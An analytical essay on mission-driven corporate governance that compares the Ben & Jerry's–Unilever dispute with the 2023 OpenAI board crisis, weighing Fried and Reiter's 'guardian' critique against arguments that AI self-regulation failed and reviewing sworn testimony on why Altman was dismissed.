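On 21 August 2026, after Fried and Reiter had published, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in the Ben & Jerry's directors' 2024 lawsuit against Unilever. He held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He wrote that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). But he let the directors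 challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen objected that the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave it the governance the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). By October the founders were trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

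This ending fits the theory less well than the events of 2021 do. Fried and Reiter class the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated", meaning that the owner had no way to end their power. Yet the owner removed all of them with two rule changes. Fried and Reiter point out in a footnote that the directors are contesting the legality of the changes, and that everyone, including Unilever, had behaved for more than four years as if nobody could remove the directors. This is a fair answer regarding the damage in those years, but Castel's ruling suggests that the directors had less legal power than either side had assumed.

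### OpenAI as the second case

OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business, while those at Ben & Jerry's could not direct the company's staff or spend its money. Fried and Reiter think this greater power put investors in greater danger. Unilever suffered large costs, but OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything when the staff threatened to leave.

The scholars think the mission suffered too. The directors seem to have dismissed Altman at least partly because they doubted that he was careful enough about safety, but he came back and most of them left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom press reports described as among the most safety-minded people at the company, later left and founded competitors. OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result", the scholars write. They also doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had chosen the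 directors.

OpenAI is a weaker example than Ben & Jerry's on both counts. The crisis threatened its investors, but they kept their stakes, and the company later became far more valuable. Fried and Reiter allow for this when they write that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, although they define double trouble by actual harm. OpenAI is evidence of the risk, but not a second case of actual harm.

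The paper's description of what the directors believed also grows stronger as the paper goes on. Its account of the crisis quotes Toner's remark in its milder form, that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Some twenty pages later, in a comparison with the chocolate maker Hershey, the paper says the directors "believed that fulfilling this mission required wiping out" the company and its investors. Toner's remark does not go that far, since an outcome can be consistent with a mission without being required by it. The nearest support for the stronger version is a memo in which the board told staff that its decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". But that decision was to dismiss Altman, and the board sent the memo while it was appointing someone else to run the company.

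Whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is harder to settle. If the directors were right about Altman, OpenAI was probably less safe after his return than it would have been had the dismissal stood. But that harm would have come from reversing the decision, and the investors, executives and staff who forced the reversal would share the blame. To show that the directors damaged their own mission, Fried and Reiter would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the board had left Altman alone. Toner and McCauley might have kept their seats and gone on asking awkward questions. Sutskever might have stayed too, though he already distrusted Altman enough to vote against him. Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so her later exit is weak evidence of what the dismissal did.

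The directors still deserve part of the blame, even though other people made their plan fail. OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, and a board planning to dismiss a popular chief executive should have foreseen how the staff and Microsoft might respond.

Much the same is true of Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever made Zinger's business permanent over the directors' objections. Fried and Reiter define guardians by their power to override investors, but in both of their cases the mission suffered when the investors' side overrode the guardians. They partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. On this evidence, double trouble is most likely when guardians have enough power to provoke investors but not enough to prevail. Weaker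 boards would not have started these fights, but stronger ones might have won them, so the evidence alone does not tell a designer whether to give guardians less power or more.

Fried has been both more generous and more definite in conversation than in the paper. "I'm not saying these people were bad people, or they did the wrong thing," he told Fortune in June 2026 (Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). But he added that safety seemed to have been harmed overall, a firmer judgement than the paper's "may well". He also said that all the board members who cared about safety were gone, which overlooks Adam D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal and is still a director, unless one assumes that safety never mattered to him.

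### Two failures among three companies

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind. At one of them, Anthropic, a large enough majority of investors can end the arrangement. They class the other two as fully insulated. Both of those had a public crisis, and Fried and Reiter think investors would be unwise to ignore that.

Meltdowns at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are weaker evidence against guardians than they seem. If each company with guardians had only an even chance of ever melting down, both would still do so one time in four. The time before the crisis also varied widely, from 21 years at Ben & Jerry's to less than five at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter do not compare these companies with ordinary ones, whose boards also have ruinous fights with owners and chief executives, so the reader can't tell how much risk the guardians added. They also drew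 their theory from the same two crises they use to support it. A proper test would need companies that install guardians in future, and Fried and Reiter predict there will be few. Gioino points out that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians, which is some evidence that people who lived through the crisis did not want to repeat it.

The number three also depends on how Fried and Reiter define the class. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which mission bodies control, because those companies have no outside investors. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because those companies' controlling bodies want much the same thing as the other shareholders. That leaves companies whose missions "from inception, were understood to be sharply at odds with investor interests". Companies chosen because their missions conflict sharply with profit are more likely to have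 had a sharp conflict. The selection is not circular, since Fried and Reiter base it on each controlling body's legal duties and not on its history, but their result is weak evidence about mission boards in general.

Ben & Jerry's fits poorly in the class even by Fried and Reiter's own test. The priorities in its 2000 agreement included sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, none of which seems sharply at odds with selling premium ice cream to progressive customers. Fried and Reiter write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the directors' successors starting a "civil war" with Unilever over Israel. They also argue that these later directors broke the terms of the deal, which required the social mission to stay consistent with its history and to be nonpartisan. If they are right, the problem was partly a failure to enforce limits that Unilever had already negotiated.

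The surprise does support the part of their case that depends least on numbers. When directors choose their own successors, a board can change a great deal over twenty years, and no outsider can correct it. Fried and Reiter expect little trouble from OpenAI's board in the short run. Its present members are cautious replacements for the people who dismissed Altman, and because rivals have caught up, holding OpenAI back would now benefit the public less. They expect the risk to grow as the people and the politics change. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a board has to "imagine successors who are not as congenial". The same warning applies to founders who can pass on control of a company.

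The scholars' case applies less to directors whom someone outside the board appoints. Fried and Reiter treat directors' power to choose their successors and their protection from investors as parts of one arrangement, and both of the failed boards they discuss had both features. But a court, a public agency or another outside institution could appoint directors whom investors had no power to remove, and neither crisis is evidence about such a board.

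### What Fried and Reiter leave open

Fried and Reiter claim less about the public interest than their title suggests. They write that they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, since such guardians might do too little, too much, or be "just right". They understand why people want guardians inside AI companies, given the possible danger to humanity and governments' limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. But they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, because rivals without guardians will rush to take up whatever the others abandon, which would be a serious problem even for a board that never made a mistake.

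Fried also discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. He does not say which dispute, or for which side. Public court filings and press reports document most of the events at Ben & Jerry's, so the disclosure matters more for the paper's judgements than for its facts. Those judgements include calling the directors' decision a boycott of Israel and saying that they went beyond their mandate, a claim Unilever had an obvious interest in establishing.

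In July 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Fried made the argument to investors in a Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026). He warned that "mission" directors control these companies, rather than chief executives or investors. These directors may own little or no stock, and their missions allow or require them to sacrifice profits. He wrote that these directors pose a risk to investors, "especially at OpenAI", and that it isn't clear they will benefit humanity. This is sound advice for someone about to buy the shares, and it is close to what OpenAI had told its own early investors. It doesn't show that humanity would do better without such directors, and Fried doesn't claim that it would.

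### Two meanings of accountability

When Fried and Reiter write that guardians answer "to nobody but themselves", they mean only that investors cannot replace the guardians, which they treat as a lack of "functional accountability". Most people would also call a director accountable if a court or a public official could enforce a legal duty against him. In both of Fried and Reiter's cases, the guardians had legally enforceable duties even though investors could not replace them.

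| Directors | Could investors replace them? | Who could hold them to legal duties or agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Yes, by voting | Shareholders, through the courts |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2000–2025 | Nobody thought so until the owner changed the bylaws in December 2025 | Courts, under Vermont company law and the merger agreement; an arbitrator, on the disputed donations |
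| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | No | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

Legal accountability of this kind is often weak. Vermont law required the Ben & Jerry's directors to act in good faith, with ordinary care and in the reasonable belief that they were serving the company's best interests, which leaves room for almost any sincere decision. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political clout to police OpenAI, and add that there is little anyone else can do if those officials don't act. Directors still face some supervision, however. An arbitrator and a judge both ruled against the Ben & Jerry's directors, and in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California stopped OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control of the business.

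The two kinds of accountability give directors different priorities. Directors whom investors can replace will pay attention to returns, while directors of a charity that an attorney general watches closely will pay attention to its purpose. Fried and Reiter observe that such monitoring would make OpenAI's directors more likely to ignore profits. Better legal supervision could therefore make a mission board far more accountable to the public without making it any safer for investors. Giving investors the vote would protect shareholders but leave everyone else with no more say than before.

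## The opposite lesson: the board was too weak, and companies cannot govern themselves

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley agreed with their critics that OpenAI's structure had failed, but thought this was because the board was too weak. In May 2024, six months after leaving the board, they wrote in The Economist that they stood by the decision to dismiss Altman. They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but now wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted*, 2024).

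They cited Altman's return to the board in March 2024 and the departure of senior staff who cared about safety. They wanted governments to create "effective regulatory frameworks now", though they admitted that badly designed laws could burden small companies and protect the early leaders from competition. They also urged policymakers to write the rules independently of the big AI companies.

Toner and McCauley had an obvious reason to blame the structure, since how well they handled the dismissal matters less if no board could have withstood the pressure. But Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), who had no such record to defend, had reached the same conclusion within a week of Altman's return. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, they called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms a "chimera" and saw "no credible way for AI companies to commit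 to moving slowly".

A promise to be cautious is worth little unless somebody can enforce it once caution becomes expensive. OpenAI had given its directors the legal power to do that, and they still lost. Lostri and colleagues thought this cast serious doubt on the many promises AI companies had made without giving anyone the power to enforce them. American federal policy at the time rested largely on such voluntary commitments. They compared this policy with cybersecurity, where the government had relied on voluntary frameworks for decades, an approach now widely considered a failure.

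The comparison with other promises is somewhat unfair. A company can follow a published testing policy for years without anyone threatening to resign, because the policy is usually far less disruptive than losing the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to enforce its mission in about the most disruptive way available. Its defeat is good evidence about restraint that seriously disrupts a company and weaker evidence about milder restraint, although a mission board exists to impose restraint even when it is disruptive.

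### How profit reaches a board that investors cannot replace

OpenAI's investors had no votes, so it isn't obvious how their interest in profit could have prevailed over the directors. The usual theory of how companies lose their principles, "amoral drift", doesn't cover this case. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term, had in mind a publicly traded company that pollutes less than it profitably could. A bidder who plans to pollute more offers a good price for the shares. Each shareholder may dislike the plan but owns too few shares to affect the result, so none feels responsible and they all sell. The directors, who want to keep their jobs, expect this and increase pollution before any bidder appears.

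Hart and Zingales suggested remedies that take power away from shareholders, including a board like that of a charitable foundation, which OpenAI already had. In the 2023 article that Fried and Reiter cite, the Harvard professor Roberto Tallarita explained why he doubted that such a board would be enough. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying that a "waterproof solution" to amoral drift might be possible, but no corporate planner had come up with one.

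In a Jotwell review of Tallarita's article, Matteo Gatti explains the reasoning. An AI company's value lies largely in its employees and their knowledge, and employees can leave. By hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders anything, and used the same talent free of the nonprofit's restrictions. Tallarita also thought that a company with a perfect contract against putting profit first would raise less money than a rival that left the question vague. A company with secure limits on profit-seeking may therefore raise too little money to compete, so a company that does raise enough probably has weaker limits.

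OpenAI's fundraising supports the second argument only in part. Microsoft accepted terms that openly put the mission first, though the terms became looser as the sums grew.

Tallarita's last argument is that company law may not work for an AI system that nobody can control. Company law deals with surprises by giving somebody the final say over the company's assets, which works for a factory because its owner can shut it down. He concluded that AI needs extraordinary legal controls, like those on nuclear weapons and biological hazards. The events at OpenAI don't support this argument, because no AI system escaped anyone's control that November. A government that waited too long would be as helpless as a board, so the argument supports acting early, whether a government or a board does it.

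### The staff and their shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, identifies "superstakeholders" as the people through whom the profit motive influenced OpenAI. These are employees and suppliers who own large stakes in a company's future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can complain, sue or sell, but engineers with shares can also stop the work.

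Employees on a plain salary have good reasons to be cautious, because they gain little when a risk succeeds and may lose their jobs when it fails. Paying them in shares weakens that caution by giving them part of the gains. AI researchers also had little reason to fear unemployment, because they were in such demand. Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so OpenAI did not have much choice. Its founders therefore made employees shareholders, despite having protected the board from shareholders.

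OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake on the day of the dismissal. As Obsolete pointed out that week, they were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal derailed the sale. An earlier sale had valued the company at $29 billion. The delayed sale closed in February 2024, with Thrive Capital buying at an $80 billion valuation. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a holding worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation was then worth about $2.8 million. Employees had had few chances to sell shares, and during the crisis some outside investors considered writing down their own stakes to zero.

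There is no public figure for what the sale was worth to a typical employee. For a sense of scale, a December 2024 headline cited in the note suggested that 400 employees could make $10 million each from a later sale.

By Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that Altman return and the board resign. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed it too.

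The letter doesn't prove that employees signed it for money. They had heard almost nothing about why the board had dismissed a chief executive many of them liked, and that alone could have made them angry. Carrying out the threat to leave for Microsoft might also have cost them money, since they would have held shares in a company with hardly any staff. But they stood to gain a lot financially if the threat worked, and once nine-tenths of the staff had signed, it was very likely to work, so each additional signer risked very little.

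The note presents its account of the crisis as speculation. The directors' immediate problem was the same whatever the staff's motives, because 70 people could not run OpenAI. Those motives matter more for predicting the next crisis. Staff acting out of loyalty or confusion might have accepted a good explanation from the board, while staff protecting their shares might have signed anyway.

If money was the main motive, a company could try to change what it pays people for. One proposal in the note is to give employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals over three years, and fewer if it doesn't. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board already drifting towards profit could choose easy targets. Three years is also short for a danger that may take decades to appear. Another proposal is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, raised by selling special bonds. One type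 would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. This would dilute everyone else's holdings, so they would have a financial reason to defend the mission. The obstacle is finding enough rich people who want to buy such bonds.

### What Microsoft could offer and withhold

The employees' threat was credible because they had somewhere to go. After announcing that it would hire Altman and Brockman, Microsoft assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too. According to The American Bazaar, Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been ready to take on OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff. Courthouse News reported that he had worried employees would leave en masse.

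Microsoft wanted OpenAI to survive. Planning documents from early 2023 show it was aiming for a $92 billion return on its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The job offer protected Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed, but it also made a collapse more likely if the directors held out.

Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI's funding and computing power. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an angry opinion piece, reports that by November 2023 OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had pledged that January, because the money came in instalments and mostly as cloud computing credits. Five months before the crisis, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.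 Nothing in Nadella's reported testimony suggests that he threatened to do so, but the directors could see the risk without being told.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law-review article, Gad Weiss calls this informal control, as opposed to the formal control that comes with votes and board seats. Venture capitalists have used it for decades by paying out their money in stages. A start-up that is running out of cash has to go back to its existing investors, and if they refuse, other investors wonder what the existing ones know. Founders have informal control as well. Investors often back a person more than a product, so a founder's threat to leave can put as much pressure on a company as an investor's threat to stop paying.

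### Why a sincere board gives in

Weiss uses a small numerical example to show that a director who cares only about the public good will sometimes give in to an investor who cares only about profit, so the problem with a mission board isn't that its directors lack courage.

Suppose such a director controls a start-up that is about to release its first product. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 points more to society but somewhat less profitable. The company is almost out of cash, and its only investor will provide more only if the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets zero points.

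| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Director's choice when free of pressure | Director's choice under pressure | Loss to society from the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

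When the product is worth 5 even without the feature, the director gives in, and is right to, because 5 is better than nothing. The pressure does the most damage when the product is worth having without the feature, because the director then has the most to lose by refusing.

Weiss assumes that if the company closes, nobody releases anything. But if OpenAI's directors had held out, most of their staff would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no mission board could restrain them. Suppose that outcome is worth −8 to society. A director who would otherwise have closed the company rather than release a product worth −5 would now release it, because −5 is better than −8.

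A mission board's ultimate threat is to let the company close rather than let it do harm. Microsoft's job offer greatly weakened that threat. Toner had said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, but this made sense only if closing the company would stop the dangerous work, and by Monday it was fairly clear that the work would move to Microsoft.

Weiss says two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too small a sample to judge such structures by, and he doesn't claim that OpenAI's history proves his theory. He also doubts that outsiders chosen for their commitment to safety will always make better decisions than insiders, who usually know more about the technology. He advises regulators to look at who really holds power in a company before relying on its legal form. This is a problem for anyone who hopes governments will make every AI company install a mission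 board, and for the campaigners who asked the attorneys general to protect OpenAI's.

### Who chose the new directors

Only the existing directors could legally appoint new ones, but Altman, whom they had just dismissed, was proposing names and asking Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, for its opinion. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a thread of text messages from 21 November 2023 between Altman, Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court released the thread, with the candidates' names visible, during Nadella's testimony in May 2026.

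Scott's "strong, strong no" was to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's links to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. The executives were more receptive to Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, and several people who had worked at Netflix or LinkedIn. Scott also suggested himself, though not very seriously.

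That evening Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that appointing him was too risky. Altman seemed to share some of these doubts, but he wanted to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He was right about the law, and the outcome partly supports him. Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection, and none of Microsoft's own suggestions was among the first three directors. Of the dozen or so people its executives discussed, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella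 had proposed, is on the board today. Altman did not get everything he wanted either. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat, while Altman had to wait for his, so the old directors evidently still had some bargaining power.

The thread shows that Microsoft's consent mattered. Altman asked whether it could accept the new board, and there is no sign that anyone asked the public, whose interests the board was supposed to protect. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He had wanted directors mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", meaning the company. That was reasonable for OpenAI's largest investor to want, but the charity's directors were supposed to protect the public's interests.

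Meyer (2023) published *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* the day after the deal. Scientific American's columnist went much further, calling the new board "entirely subordinate to Altman". The texts don't support that, since Altman was plainly settling for a board he had not freely chosen. Tallarita had a subtler worry about "cognitive distance", his term for the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. According to Board Agenda, he thought the old board might have had too little of it because so many members were AI experts, and that the new one, with more mainstream business people, might have too little as well.

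### Strong enough to cause a crisis, too weak to win it

Fried and Reiter cite the events of that week to show how much damage directors can do when investors cannot stop them, while Lostri and colleagues cite them as evidence that such directors can achieve little. Both can be right, because a board may have the power to dismiss a chief executive but not the power to keep him from returning.

OpenAI's legal documents gave the board full power to dismiss Altman, which took four votes and a video call. But keeping him out depended on several hundred employees turning up for work on Monday, a supplier keeping the computers running and investors continuing to fund the company. No legal document could have secured their cooperation. In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) describes OpenAI's board as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it", although the staff put at least as much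 pressure on the board as the investors did.

The accountability reading explains how the crisis began, but it explains much less about who wins such a fight. A reader who knew only that the directors answered to nobody would have expected them to win.

The self-regulation reading explains how the crisis ended. It predicts that a mission board will lose whenever its decision hurts staff and funders enough, however well the law protects the directors' seats. But it doesn't explain why the board fought at all. If the simplest version of amoral drift were right, the directors would have quietly given way year after year and never fired Altman.

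The two readings also lead to different predictions. If mission boards have too much power, investors should eventually suffer large and lasting losses because directors put the mission first. If mission boards have too little power, investors should come through each crisis largely intact, and directors who have seen a board defeated should become reluctant to try again. The outcome for OpenAI's investors supports the view that mission boards have too little power. The calm on OpenAI's board since then is weaker evidence, because Fried and Reiter expected that too.

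The OpenAI crisis was one badly prepared attempt at self-governance, so it cannot settle whether companies can govern themselves. The directors had neither the staff's support nor independent money, and they had explained almost nothing. *Amoral Drift* itself raises the possibility that they misread the mood of the employees and Microsoft. A better test would be a mission board that overruled its investors on something expensive, for a reason the staff understood, and had enough money to withstand the investors' opposition. Its defeat would be strong evidence that companies cannot govern themselves, while its success would suggest that they can and that OpenAI's directors lost because they prepared poorly.

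A company that wants to avoid such a fight could take away its board's power to dismiss the chief executive, as the accountability reading implies, or give the board the support that OpenAI's directors lacked. A later Lawfare article favors the second option, and proposes keeping a strong board or trust at the top and adding internal safety teams that report to it and are outside the chief executive's direct control. According to the article, almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the old board was replaced. Such teams would give a board better information and some allies among the staff. They would not give it its own source of computing power, and OpenAI has since committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, GeekWire reported.

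OpenAI's employees could escape their board's restrictions by moving to Microsoft, but moving wouldn't have freed them from a law that bound both companies. In Weiss's example, if the law required the safety feature in every product, the investor would gain nothing by threatening to fund a less careful company in the same country. This is the best argument for the self-regulation reading, and it holds even if the directors are sensible and the investors mean well. But it depends on lawmakers passing such a law and enforcing it while the companies and their backers lobby against it.

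### When the staff pushed the other way

A lobbying dispute inside OpenAI in 2026 complicates the theory that employees with shares always side with profit. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), has campaigned against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The group had said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

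They paid the first half of the donation. Brockman said it was personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At the beginning of June 2026, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a company statement on politics for staff (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). The published version said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

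In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) also found that OpenAI workers' political giving was closer to their main competitor's position than to their own leaders' position.

In 2023 staff pressure had restored a chief executive whom the board wanted to restrain, but in 2026 staff opposed one of the company's top executives and supported outside restraint. It's hard to say how much their pressure achieved. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in saying so. Leading the Future had expected Brockman's second payment by the end of March, so he had already missed the deadline before the June exchange. The group could manage without his money because it had received $50 million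 from Andreessen Horowitz.

Still, the dispute counts against the claim that people paid in shares will always put profit first. It fits a more modest version of the superstakeholder theory, in which staff will restrain their leaders when doing so costs them little. Stricter regulation might one day reduce the value of their shares, but nobody's share sale depended on Brockman's second $25 million. In November 2023 the board asked employees to accept an unexplained decision that might have wiped out their savings. A board that wants their support will probably have to explain its decisions better or ask them to risk less.

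## Why the directors acted, and how they handled it

Most of the evidence that has come out since OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, much of it given under oath, suggests they did so because they no longer believed what their chief executive told them. The directors never published a full account of their reasons, and Vinod Khosla and the accelerationists attributed the dismissal to effective altruism. If they were right, the crisis shows what can happen when people with strong beliefs about AI catastrophe control an AI company.

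### The explanations of 2023 and 2024

The board gave one reason for removing Altman in the announcement OpenAI published on 17 November 2023. It wrote that his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors invoked the mission but mentioned no dispute about safety.

Bloomberg soon reported another explanation, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. An unnamed source said the board and Altman had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. This explanation suited anyone who wanted to blame effective altruism.

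On his first night as interim chief executive, Emmett Shear wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear 2023). He added that he would not have taken the job without their support for "commercializing our awesome models". Shear had only the directors' word for their reasons, and they badly needed to calm Microsoft and the staff. The word "specific" also does not rule out a more general worry about safety. His remark about commercialisation is harder to explain away, because directors who wanted OpenAI to stop selling its products would hardly have hired him on those terms.

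The company had told employees something similar over the weekend, in a message quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023). The company ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communications.

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to conduct what became the fullest inquiry. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about safety or security, how fast OpenAI was developing AI, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale also concluded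 that the directors had described their reasons accurately on 17 November.

WilmerHale's clients sat on a board that had just taken Altman back, so any finding that helped him or the company calls for caution. It was convenient for an AI company to announce that the dispute had nothing to do with safety. But some findings helped the people who had dismissed Altman, which makes those findings more credible. For example, Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that WilmerHale had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

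OpenAI published only a few paragraphs summarizing WilmerHale's report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its conclusions. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board eight months before the dismissal, testified in 2026 that OpenAI's failure to publish the full report troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but she was right about this.

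### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not judge the board. But by then the lawyers had questioned most of the people involved in the dismissal.

Ilya Sutskever's evidence does the most to explain how the directors came to act. He wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In his sworn deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said that one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and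 kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He told the lawyers that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession in 2023. A critic could fairly call this plotting, but Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, not an outsider from a charity.

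Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and that he counted building safe AGI among those goals. He still owned OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by making its chief executive look bad. More importantly, he wrote the memo before the vote, so whether or not it was accurate, he did not invent this motive afterwards to defend himself.

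Toner's account agrees with his. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that, in video testimony, she said Sutskever's approach to her was the starting point. She said the directors had acted because of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Her concerns, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, were Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and two senior managers' complaints about how he ran the company.

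McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice summarised as complaints from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty, and had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

The agreement of three directors counts for less if they all heard the same stories from the same person. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about a series of episodes, he usually answered that Murati had told him about them and that he had believed her. He hadn't checked with the other people she mentioned. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned the importance of "firsthand knowledge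 for matters like this".

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the directors a firmer reason for distrust, because they knew from their own experience, not from Murati, what Altman had and hadn't told them. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Zilis said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about such a big release happening without any communication with the board.

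Murati, the board's main source of evidence, confirmed much of what Sutskever had attributed to her. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted Altman to stay, and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. Robertson and colleagues quote her as saying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

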